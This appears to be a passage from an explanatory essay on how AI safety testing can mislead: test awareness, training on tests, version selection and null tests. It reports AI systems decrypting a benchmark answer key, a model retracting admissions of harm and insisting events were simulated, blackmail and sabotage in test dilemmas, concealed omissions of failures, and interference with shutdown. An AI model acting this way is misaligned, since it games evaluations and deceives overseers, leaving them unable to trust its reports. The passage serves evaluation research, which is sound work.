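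The office assistant might take a mention of an auditor in the prompt as a sign of a test, so its developer could use the same method to decide whether the omissions come from concealment or habit. The developer would teach one copy that auditors check only reports written under a deadline, and the other that they check only reports written without one. If the first copy made far fewer omissions under a deadline than the second, that would suggest concealment.

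### Learning from the test

People can get better at a test just by taking it. A 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that scores on ability tests rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on a second attempt. A frozen language model doesn't improve in this way, but its successors may train on published descriptions of the test. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models on documents about how safety tests work made the models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. For experiments on a well-known blackmail scenario, researchers at Anthropic chose models whose initial training had ended before the scenario became public.

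A model can also use what it knows about a test while taking it. Heidari and colleagues describe two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

Within a single run, a tester's questions may affect what happens next. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's researchers sometimes got the model to admit some chance of real harm, then asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. The model's answer to a question mid-run is therefore a poor guide to what it would have done or written without the question.

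The effect of an intervention can also fade quickly. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the decision, but only 40 per cent if the model took three turns in between. A tester who measured only the next action would have greatly overestimated how well the reminder worked.

### Training the agent on the test

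Developers usually test a model to improve it, and the improvement can make the test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which cut misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also gave good ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

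But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Before the training, the test score was some guide to behaviour elsewhere, because the same disposition probably affected both. Afterwards the score had improved but the audit results had not, so the score was a worse guide. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

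The model generalised better when it was instead trained on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations looked very little like the test, but about 3 million tokens of them worked as well on it as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on an audit.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using unfamiliar situations, because Claude had also rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, so the quality of the answers seems to have mattered a great deal. Still, the audit result is better evidence of a general change than the score on the original test, because neither kind of training material resembled the audit so closely.

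Choosing between versions can distort a score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a program that all leave out 10 per cent of failures, and gives each 60 runs. There is about a three-in-four chance that at least one version will show an omission rate of 5 per cent or less. If the developer releases the version with the best score, that score will probably be too good. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen version on a fresh set of runs.

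### When evidence about one version bears on the next

If the weights, system prompt, scaffold and settings haven't changed, old results still apply. Customers can't always check this, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

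Kaplan recommends checking whether such a change is real with a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to see how much they differ by chance. If the office assistant's omission rate is 55 per cent, two sets of 60 runs from an unchanged program will differ by more than 18 percentage points about one time in twenty. A new version whose omission rate measured 45 per cent might therefore be no better than the old one. For a 5-point difference to be equally unlikely by chance, each version would need about 760 runs.

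The test settings also have to match those in use. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked unchanged until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose. A company that tested the retrained model with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, could expose customers to a change that its test had missed.

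Models with similar training can behave differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same final training can adopt different values, depending on documents they trained on earlier.

Anthropic made a mistake in choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle, and the other had not. Employees found the second version more useful. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the chance variation among earlier versions. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out those tasks probably contributed to its misalignment. The tests had shown that any difference in safety was too small for them to detect reliably, which did not mean the two versions were equally safe.

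Even a clear improvement may have more than one explanation. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than the old one. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that it may care less about preserving itself, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with any procedure people have set up. The two explanations imply different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't involve a shutdown procedure, so the comparison can't show how the new model will behave in that case.

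Suppose the office assistant's developer reads the testers' report and adds an instruction to the system prompt: "When there is a deadline, always mention failed steps." If the new version leaves out the failure in 2 of 60 runs with a deadline and a hidden failure, the instruction has clearly worked for those jobs. But it may not have changed what the assistant tells a user who has no deadline and has threatened to cancel the contract. The old results give the testers a reason to check that case, but only runs of the new version can show how it behaves there.
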